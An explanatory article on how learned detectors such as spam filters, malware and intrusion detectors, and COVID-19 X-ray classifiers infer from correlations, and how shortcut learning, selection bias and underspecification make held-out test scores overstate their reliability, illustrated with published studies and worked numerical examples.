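# Learned detectors, inference from correlation, and over-trust

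## What is a learned detector, and what does it infer from?

A learned detector is a program that flags certain cases, such as spam messages, using patterns drawn from examples instead of rules that somebody wrote. Spam filters are the most familiar kind, but other detectors look for malware (software designed to do harm), intrusions into a computer network, weapons in camera footage, or essays that a chatbot wrote. Developers generally collect many past cases and label each one, for example as "spam" or "not spam". A training program then finds which measurable properties go with which label. Given a new case, the finished detector measures those properties, combines them into a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

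A learned detector infers a label from statistical association. It has learned which properties came with that label in the past, but not why they did. People disagree about how much that matters.

### Signatures and hand-written rules

Older detectors look for signatures, which are patterns written in advance to match known threats. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2007 manual from the US standards agency, gives the example of an e-mail with an attachment called "freepics.exe", a sign of a known piece of malware. Checking for signatures is string comparison, and it works very well on threats already catalogued. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Malicious files change quickly in practice. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day.

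Hand-written rules are looser than signatures but have similar problems. Early spam filters looked for words like "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounted that ordinary mail sometimes contains those words too, and that spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra". *A Plan for Spam* (2002), an essay by the programmer Graham that helped to make statistical filters popular, reported that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of his ordinary mail. Graham spent about six months writing software to look for further signs of spam. He found the last few percent very hard to catch, and he lost more innocent messages as he made the filters stricter.

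### How developers build one

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) described one of the first learned spam filters in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. For their most realistic trial, they took 2,593 messages from one user's mail of the previous year, each labelled "junk" or "legitimate". They turned each message into a list of features, which are measurable properties that the detector can use. Most of the candidate features were words, recorded as present or absent. About 35 were phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 were other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment, whether it arrived at night, and how much of the subject line consisted of symbols. People thought up the phrases and other properties, most of them in one short brainstorming meeting, but nobody decided how much each feature should count. The program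 kept the 500 features that carried the most information about the label and calculated their weights from the data.

Training, in this filter, is counting. For each feature the program records how often it occurs in junk and how often in legitimate mail. Bayes' theorem then turns the counts into a score:

$$P(\text{junk}\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{junk})\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{junk})}{P(\text{junk})\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{junk})+P(\text{legit})\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

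Here *x* is the message, the *x*ᵢ are its features, and each *P*(*x*ᵢ | junk) is a frequency from the training messages. Multiplying the frequencies treats the features as independent within each class. But words such as "free" and "money" tend to appear together, so the formula counts some evidence twice and pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their scores were accurate as probabilities, but they found them good enough for separating junk from the rest.

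The last step is to test the detector on held-out examples, which are labelled cases from the same source that the training program never saw. Without this test, a detector that had only memorised its training messages would look perfect. Sahami and colleagues tested theirs on the 222 messages that reached the same user in the following week.

Modern detectors are much larger but follow a similar plan. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a malware detector trained on 2,626,000 files and tested on 606,000 files that appeared over the next twelve weeks. Each file becomes a row of 2,568 numbers, which cover its size, byte frequencies, header entries, digital certificate details, and the warnings a parsing tool issues when opening it. The training method builds decision trees instead of simply counting, and each of its 500 rounds corrects errors left by earlier ones.

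The labels in EMBER2024 came from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did in a rescan at least a month after the file first appeared. They discarded the files in between. "Malicious" in this training set therefore means that several antivirus products flagged the file, and the test probably excludes the files that are hardest to judge.

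### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and the results from Sahami and colleagues' test week show both.

| | Filter flagged it | Filter let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 36 (true positives) | 9 (false negatives) | 45 |
| Legitimate | 3 (false positives) | 174 (true negatives) | 177 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real targets that the detector flags, here 36 of 45, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 3 of 177, or 1.7%. Each rate describes one row of the table, so neither gives the chance that a flagged message is junk, which also depends on how common junk is.

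The true-positive and false-positive rates both depend on the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a machine-learning teaching page, gives the example of two e-mails, one scored 0.99 and the other 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Raising the threshold lowers true positives and false positives together. A filter that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%, so one rate means little without the other. Joyce and colleagues report that their detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they add that many malware tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The same detector would catch fewer malicious files at that lower rate.

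The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss, so the training data cannot determine it. Sahami and colleagues flagged a message as junk only if its score exceeded 99.9%, because losing a real message hurts a user far more than seeing a piece of junk. According to NIST, many organisations that monitor networks instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which takes up more of their analysts' time. The buyer of a security product may not be able to choose the threshold. Belak (2022), writing from inside a security vendor, points out in *The Beautiful Lies of Machine Learning in Security* that the vendor often fixes it, even though the right balance differs from one organisation to the next.

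Better features can reduce both errors. In an earlier experiment, Sahami and colleagues held the threshold at 99.9% and changed only the filter's features. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of junk and wrongly flagged 6.6% of legitimate mail. With the phrases and non-text features added, it caught 98.3% of junk and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail. The test had only 251 messages, so the zero is weak evidence of the true error rate, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

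### What a score of 95% rests on

Suppose a filter trains on 500 spam messages and 500 ordinary ones. The even split is plausible, since ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quoted a figure of 50–70% for the share of Gmail's incoming messages that are spam. The word "prize" occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the ordinary ones, so a message that contains it is spam with probability 200/210, or about 95%.

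Now a lottery company installs the filter. Its staff write about prizes all day, and 200 of every 500 ordinary messages in its mailbox contain the word. If the spam is the same as before, 400 messages contain "prize" and 200 of them are spam. The true probability that such a message is spam is therefore 50%, which is what someone would have guessed without reading it. Based on this word alone, the filter still outputs 95%. It stored a frequency from other people's mail but not the reason for it, so it cannot detect that the reason no longer applies.

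Real mailboxes have the same problem. MCPmag mentions press releases, which look much like spam but which a working journalist needs to receive. Conversely, Graham, who programs in a language called Lisp, found that the word "Lisp" worked almost as a password for his mailbox, because plenty of his real mail contained it and none of his spam did. The word would not help filter most other people's mail. He concluded that each user's filter should train on that user's own messages. That would fix the lottery company's filter too, because the stored figure for "prize" would drop to 50% and the filter would have to rely on other words. The filter failed because the company's mailbox did not match the training distribution, the population of cases from which the training examples in effect came.

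Retraining would still only replace one frequency with another. A message is spam because somebody sent it in bulk to people who had not asked for it. Such senders use the word "prize" because they want replies, while a lottery company uses it for a quite different purpose. One way to separate correlation from cause is to imagine changing only the feature. Removing "prize" from a spam message lowers its score, and adding the word to a friend's letter raises the letter's score, but neither change affects whether the message is spam.

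One of Sahami and colleagues' three false positives is close to this experiment. Someone had forwarded a junk message to the user, adding the line "Check out this spam..." above the full text, so nearly all the words came from junk mail. The user counted the message as legitimate because of who had sent it and why, but the filter had little means of measuring either.

Some correlations are more fragile than others. Graham argued for filtering by content because a spammer has to deliver a sales pitch, and can't remove every trace of it without giving up the sale. That reason is likely to last, so the correlation is too. Sahami and colleagues' filter also used the fact that junk is often sent at night, which senders could easily change. Graham's filter found that "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, but bright red is about as easy to give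 up as a sending time. The filter's table of counts doesn't distinguish lasting associations from accidental ones. A decision rule that relies on an accidental association is called a shortcut.

### The argument from correlation

The lottery mailbox suggests a general argument about learned detectors, which makes three claims:

1. Detectors learn correlations between features and labels.
2. So they lack understanding of what they detect.
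3. So they fail where their training data is thin.

The claim about correlations is hardly disputed as a description of training. Belak, who does not oppose the technology, describes the features that training picks out as predictive but arbitrary, as if the weather helped to identify a cat. The argument's two inferences are less secure. Whether a system that learned from correlations can understand anything depends on what "understand" means, and perhaps on the system, since what is true of a table of word counts may not be true of a large neural network. Detectors that are not learned can also lack understanding. NIST wrote that signature tools, which are not trained on examples, have "little understanding" of many of the protocols they monitor.

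The claim about understanding isn't needed to explain failure on thin data. Graham had to give some spam probability to words his filter had never seen, and he chose 0.4 by trial and error. That number carries no information about the particular word. In a larger test, Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had caught at first. On the ordinary test set, the detector scored a randomly chosen harmless file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time. When the malicious files came from the set-aside group, this happened about 4.6% of the time, some fifteen times as often. The training set presumably contained little that resembled these files, though they may also be harder for anyone to tell from harmless software.

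Learned detectors can still work well, and spam filtering is the standard example. Graham's filter, trained on his own mail, missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no innocent ones. When spammers changed a spelling, a filter of this kind learned the new one from the next batch of labelled mail, without anyone writing a rule. Within months of the essay, Graham counted more than 30 statistical filters, including Apple's and MSN's. Google now claims on its *Gmail* page that the service blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how often it blocks innocent mail. Spam also suits the method unusually well because examples are plentiful and users keep labelling new ones. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) describes a language model at Google that reviews user-reported spam every day.

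The practical risk is that people trust detectors more than the evidence supports, and this risk grows when a detector works well. Graham wrote that false positives become more dangerous as a spam filter improves, because users stop looking at what it catches. A lottery company clerk who has found only junk in the spam folder for a year has little reason to open it the week the filter puts a winner's claim there.

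## Why does a detector learn the wrong cue, and why does its test score not show it?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, examined the act in 1904 and found no tricks. Hans could answer strangers too, which made a secret signal from his owner unlikely.

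The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 by changing the conditions one at a time. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of another test, in which von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that nobody present knew the sum. Hans was right 3 times in 31. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

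In Clever Hans's ordinary performances, the questioner always knew the answer, so the horse would have tapped the same number whether he could add or was watching the questioner's face. More performances of the same kind would not have shown which he was doing. The usual test of a learned detector has the same weakness. The test cases come from the same source as the training cases, so a wrong cue that works in training will usually work in the test too.

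### Training looks for the lowest average error

The spam filter described earlier learned by counting words. Most modern detectors learn by searching through a large family of possible decision rules for one that makes few mistakes on the training examples. In symbols, training looks for

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the rule's answer, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected penalty over the whole training distribution.

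The formula contains inputs, labels and penalties, but not the reason an input has its label. Any feature that lowers the average penalty is therefore useful, regardless of why it correlates with the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a program trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a rule based on the background does well, but it fails on a landbird photographed at a lake.

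### An example with two cues

Suppose a company collects 10,000 malicious phone apps and 10,000 harmless ones to train a detector. The detector can use two cues. One is behaviour, such as whether the app secretly sends out the user's contacts, which matches the label 85% of the time, both in the collected data and everywhere else. The other is the store the app came from. In the collected data, 97% of the malicious apps came from unofficial stores and 97% of the harmless ones from the official store. Assume the cues are independent given the label, so that within each group of apps, malicious or harmless, knowing the store doesn't help predict behaviour.

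| Store | Behaviour | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | Chance of malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial | Suspicious | 8,245 | 45 | 99.5% |
| Unofficial | Normal | 1,455 | 255 | 85.1% |
| Official | Suspicious | 255 | 1,455 | 14.9% |
| Official | Normal | 45 | 8,245 | 0.5% |

When the cues agree, the best verdict is the one they both indicate. When they disagree, the store gives odds of 97:3 for one verdict and behaviour gives odds of 85:15 for the other, so the combined odds favour the store's verdict by about 5.7 to 1. The rule with the fewest errors therefore flags every app from an unofficial store and no others, regardless of behaviour. On a held-out test, this rule is right 97% of the time and a rule based on behaviour alone is right 85% of the time, so anyone choosing by test score would pick the store rule.

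Now the company installs the detector on phones that accept apps only from the official store. Only the bottom two rows of the table can occur there, and neither reaches a 50% chance of malware, so the detector labels every app harmless and catches no malware. The behaviour rule would still catch 85% of the malware and be right about 85% of the harmless apps, so the company chose the worse detector for these phones by relying on the test score.

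The detector retains some of the behavioural information, because it still gives suspicious apps a higher score than normal ones. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would make it flag exactly the apps that the behaviour rule flags. But this would cut its accuracy on the original test from 97% to 91%, so the developers would have no reason to do it based on that test.

### How collecting data creates a correlation

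The store might match the label so well only because of how the developers collected the apps. Suppose malware is equally common in official and unofficial stores, but the developers get their malicious apps from an archive drawn mostly from unofficial stores and their harmless ones from the official store's bestseller list. An app's chance of entering the collection then depends on both its label and its store.

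A causal diagram of this example has an arrow from "malicious" to "suspicious behaviour", because somebody wrote the app to steal contacts and it does. "Malicious" and "store" have no arrow between them, but each has an arrow to "collected", and the developers see only collected apps. The store strongly predicts the label among those apps, even though it doesn't help predict the label among all apps. This is selection bias, and collecting more data in the same way would reproduce it.

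A correlation can also hold in the world and still be spurious for the task. For example, waterbirds do spend more time near water. The survey calls such correlations "world-induced", and calls those created by data collection "sampling-induced". Its example of the second kind is a set of photographs in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

If official stores screened out most malware, so that only 3% of their apps were malicious, the detector's low scores would be about right. It would still catch no malware, but the stores would contain much less of it. If the correlation came from selection instead, an app scored at 14.9% could have an 85% chance of being malware. The training data look the same in both cases, so the company has to know how they were collected to tell which case applies.

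### Why held-out tests miss shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning" and give a small example. They drew 4,000 pictures, half containing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to label these pictures with 100% accuracy. But because it had learned position and ignored shape, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, on 2,000 new pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere.

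The network would have kept its perfect score if the new pictures had followed the old pattern. At least three rules solve the original task, since the network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answers on a test from the same source, so that test can't show which one the network learned. The test has to break the link between the cue and the label, as Pfungst did when he arranged for nobody to know the sum.

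Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and, in this set-up, averages the results. This kept it from using position, and it scored 100% on both sets of pictures. But it could have done so by counting white pixels instead of learning shape, because the new pictures varied only the position. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to vary the size as well.

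A model doesn't learn every false cue in its training data. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) planted false cues in training pictures to spoil the data for companies that copy it from websites without permission. On a set of everyday photographs, a tint that differed by class cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87.2% to 47.5%, while marks imitating dust on the lens left accuracy at 88.1%. On chest X-rays, a harder task, the same dust marks cut accuracy from 93.7% to 35.8%, close to guessing among three classes.

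According to the survey, models tend to learn a shortcut when the proper features are noisier than the false ones or harder to learn. This fits the two-cue example, in which the detector relied on the store because behaviour was the noisier cue. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common penalty function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. Even when a few training examples break the shortcut, a very large network may memorise them, according to the survey, and so get their labels right without learning anything useful about new cases.

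In their most practical experiment, Müller and colleagues used 8,000 photographs of ten models of used car. They added a pattern that people could hardly see to the training pictures, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 94.8% to 15.2%. The problem showed up in the score because the test pictures lacked the pattern. When a false cue comes from a mistake in data collection, the test pictures usually contain it too, and the score stays high.

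### When equal scores hide different models

In the app example, the data favored the store rule, which had the best test score. In the stars and moons example, shape and position both give a perfect score, so the data favor neither. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. Factors other than the data then determine which model the developers get.

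They give a simple case from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people *I* grows according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. For instance, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The two settings fit the early data equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first setting and about 4.5% under the second. More precise fitting of the early cases would not help anyone choose between them.

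To see whether real neural networks have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the 50 models scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

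Underspecification explains only part of this result. The random seed accounts for the differences between the models, but those differences were far smaller than the average drop in accuracy, which was 56 points. All 50 models had learned to rely on something that pixelation destroys, so a different seed would not have prevented a large drop.

A spread of a few points can still matter to someone choosing a model. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values. The versions' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have seen this difference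 in the standard test results.

### The COVID-19 X-ray detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that this accuracy came from a flaw in the data. Several of the published systems were trained on COVID-positive X-rays from one source and COVID-negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the image, would match the diagnosis perfectly.

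DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt detectors of this kind using 408 positive X-rays from a public collection and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The collection's compilers had gathered its images from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Janizek later told his university's Allen School (2021) that such data allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

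The detectors performed well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also trained new detectors on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These detectors did well on Spanish X-rays but poorly on the original collection, so collecting both classes in one region had not been enough to prevent shortcuts.

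A drop in performance on new data can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. "COVID-19" might also have meant different things in the two collections. X-rays printed in papers probably show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

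To find the cues, they mapped the image regions that most affected each verdict. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the edges of the picture, arrows drawn on it, and the small markers that show the body's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources.

Such maps can be hard to interpret, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of positive images raised the detector's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and a marker from a negative image lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The swap did not change the lungs in either image, so this is strong evidence that the detectors used the markers.

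DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. They measured half the performance disappearing at the new hospitals, but their conclusion also depends on what produced the half that remained. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at both old and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, sex will help to predict the diagnosis in both. The study showed that such shortcuts could survive a test at an outside hospital, but not exactly how much they contributed. Passing an outside test is therefore better evidence that a detector relies on signs of disease than passing a test on held-out X-rays from the original hospitals, but it still doesn't prove it.

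The detectors in the study were reconstructions, so the numbers do not measure any particular published system. The researchers built and examined hundreds of detectors to cover the range of models that randomness in training can produce, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The harm to patients was probably small. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, perhaps only for research, but DeGrave thought that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

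Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as false cues. These are harder to remove than a marker, because covering up the lettering doesn't change them.

### Do larger pretrained models still take shortcuts?

Most of these experiments used networks that are now old and small. Developers today often start with a model pretrained on a huge general collection of data and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own labelled examples. The general collection may include many cases in which a shortcut fails, such as cows on beaches, which ought to help the model avoid the shortcut.

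D'Amour and colleagues found that fine-tuning a larger image model, first trained on a much bigger collection, helped up to a point. The model averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for the smaller network, but 30 fine-tuned versions still differed about nine times as much on those photographs as on the ordinary test. The researchers also used the language model BERT to build 100 versions of a system that judges whether two sentences mean similar things. The versions scored about equally well on the standard test. Yet the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

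DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray detectors also learned shortcuts, despite starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, described shortcut learning as a problem across medical imaging that isn't limited to COVID-19 or particular network designs, and that more data doesn't necessarily solve. This evidence doesn't show how often the largest models of 2026 take shortcuts. They were trained on far more varied data than the models in these experiments, and their failure rates could be quite different.

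The two-cue example suggests what a better model would change. If developers fine-tune it on the same apps and it reads behaviour no more accurately than before, the store rule still has the lowest error, and the company's detector still catches nothing. But suppose the model has learned enough about software for its reading of behaviour to match the label 98% of the time. When the cues disagree, the odds are now 98:2 for behaviour against 97:3 for the store, so the best rule relies on behaviour. The detector then gives an official-store app that behaves suspiciously a score of about 60% and flags it.

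## Which wrong cues have been found in security detectors?

Researchers have trained real Android malware detectors on collections with the same flaw as the invented company's. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, the official store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app markets. Harmless and malicious apps drawn from this archive will therefore probably differ by store, unless the developers check for it.

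Arp and colleagues built two collections of apps to measure the effect on a detector's score. Both had the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also had 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and the other had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on each collection, using the features of two published detectors. DREBIN uses properties such as an app's permissions and the web addresses in its code, and OPSEQS uses sequences of machine instructions. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

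| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN | True-positive rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| DREBIN | Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS | True-positive rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| OPSEQS | Precision | 82.2% | 71.3% |

With DREBIN's features, the number of malicious apps missed per 1,000 rose from 36 to 154. Accuracy barely changed, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless and a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right 91% of the time. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the classifier was partly identifying which store an app came from.

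The drop doesn't measure exactly how much the store cue contributed. Malware that got past Google's own checks may be inherently harder to recognise, which would explain some of the difference. On the other hand, the researchers trained a new classifier for the second collection. A detector trained on the Chinese malware instead, then installed on phones that only use Google Play, might do worse than 84.6%.

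### Wrong cues in source code

VulDeePecker is a neural network that searches source code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Arp and colleagues studied the part of its training data that concerns buffers, which are fixed-size regions of memory. A program with a buffer vulnerability may, for example, write more into a buffer than it can hold. This part of the data consists of 39,757 short code excerpts, 26% of which contain a vulnerability.

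The researchers read a sample by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. In the whole dataset, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in excerpts without a vulnerability, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. Size alone doesn't make a buffer safe, because the danger depends on what the program writes into it. But these sizes are too rare to explain much of a score on almost 40,000 excerpts. The most common size they list, 100, occurred 6,364 times, 67.8% of them in excerpts without a vulnerability, which is close to the 74% for the whole dataset.

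Arp and colleagues trained VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerable code, and used an explanation method to find the ten tokens (small pieces of code) that most influenced its classification of each excerpt. A placeholder for a number, often a buffer size, was in the top ten for 71% of excerpts, and an opening bracket was in the top ten for 61%, although brackets are common in both vulnerable and safe code. They concluded that the network relied on combinations of accidental features.

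Their evidence about buffer sizes is indirect. VulDeePecker's preparation step replaces numbers with placeholders, and they point out that nobody can then tell how big a buffer is or whether its contents fit. The same step cuts each excerpt to 50 tokens, which can remove the line that determines whether the code is vulnerable. When an excerpt lacks the decisive information, the detector can only reach a correct verdict by relying on something else.

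Clearer evidence comes from a comparison with a linear classifier that the researchers trained to look only at runs of up to three adjacent tokens. At a false-positive rate of 2.9% for both detectors, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of vulnerable excerpts and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%, although the linear classifier was about 18 times smaller. The linear classifier cannot follow a value from the line where a program sets it to the line where the program uses it, so a high score on this dataset does not require that ability, and VulDeePecker's score is not evidence that VulDeePecker has it. Some of the short runs may still be reasonable cues, since certain C functions are risky and their names would appear in those runs.

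The third experiment concerned programs that work out who wrote a piece of code. Researchers commonly test these on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from the 2017 contest, in which 204 people each solved the same eight problems. Contestants have limited time, so most paste a personal template of useful functions into every entry, whether or not they need it. Two leading attribution methods had learned to recognise these templates. When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both methods dropped by 48%.

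They then deleted the unused code from the training files as well and trained both methods again. Accuracy ended only 6% and 7% below where it had started. The remaining code had always contained most of the information needed to recognise an author, but the methods had relied on the template because it was easier to use. This is the most encouraging of the four results, because cleaning the data fixed most of the problem.

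Whether the template counts as a wrong cue depends on the purpose. It is useful for matching two anonymous contest entries. But code written outside a contest can't be counted on to contain a template, so a program that relies on one would be much worse at identifying who wrote that code than its contest score suggests.

### Wrong cues in network traffic

KITSUNE is a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. It computes 115 features for each packet, the unit in which networks send data, and passes them through 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a final network. Its developers released a 119-minute recording of a network with three PCs and nine smart devices. The malware Mirai starts to spread among the devices 74 minutes into the recording.

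Arp and colleagues compared KITSUNE with a rule that uses one feature, the number of packets in a ten-second window. The rule raises an alarm if the count falls outside the range

$$\big[\,Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),\;\; Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big]$$

where a quarter of the windows in clean traffic have counts below *Q*₁ and three quarters have counts below *Q*₃. This is the standard way to mark outliers on a boxplot. At a false-positive rate of practically zero, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and KITSUNE caught 87.3%.

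The rule did so well because the recording made the attack obvious. Traffic volume changed sharply when Mirai started, and all ordinary activity seems to have stopped at the same moment. In a real network, an infection would probably account for a tiny share of the traffic. Arp and colleagues argue that if counting packets is enough to pass a test, passing it doesn't justify a detector with 13 neural networks. They do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in practice, or that KITSUNE can't detect other attacks.

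In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) found a wrong cue in a detector for VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel. The detector's developers had reported precision and true-positive rates of at least 99.9%. The detector is a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded connection. To see how it classified traffic, Jacobs and colleagues approximated it with a small decision tree. A tree that checked only three bytes classified every test case the same way the network did.

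All three bytes were near the start of the recording, in a part that contains no information about whether a connection uses a VPN. The dataset's makers had saved all the ordinary recordings with an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, but about 90% of the VPN recordings without one. Removing the header moves everything after it forward, so byte 49 held a protocol code, always 6 or 17, in most VPN recordings. In ordinary recordings it held part of a machine's hardware address, usually a larger number. Checking whether byte 49 was at most 17 sorted almost all the recordings correctly.

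To test this explanation, the researchers changed bytes in the recordings and ran the network again. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is the true-positive rate. The score is 1 when both are perfect.

| Bytes changed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

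Changing the three bytes in the tree made no difference, so the network did not depend on them alone. The tree had matched the network's verdicts without including everything the network used. Because the missing header shifts every later byte, the same clue was available in many other places. The fourth row of the table is the most informative, because the first 64 bytes do not show whether a connection uses a VPN, yet changing them removed a large part of the network's performance. The last row is harder to interpret, because the first 128 bytes probably include some of the connection's contents.

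Removing one false cue can leave others in place. Jacobs and colleagues saw this again with CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of simulated attacks. The attacks came from machines outside the monitored network, and the ordinary traffic came from machines inside it. A detector trained on the data used a counter in each packet that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops at each router. They removed the counter and then other prominent fields until only some optional packet settings remained. A detector retrained on those settings alone still had an F1 score of 0.990.

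### How common these problems are in security research

The systems in these experiments came from well-regarded research, and Arp and colleagues wanted to know how typical they were. They selected 30 papers published at the four leading computer security conferences over the previous ten years, on subjects from malware to online scams. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, or "pitfalls", and a third helped settle disagreements.

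Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem. It affected 90% of the papers at least in part. In 73% of the papers, the developers trained their systems on information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. More than half of the papers tested their systems only in a laboratory. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

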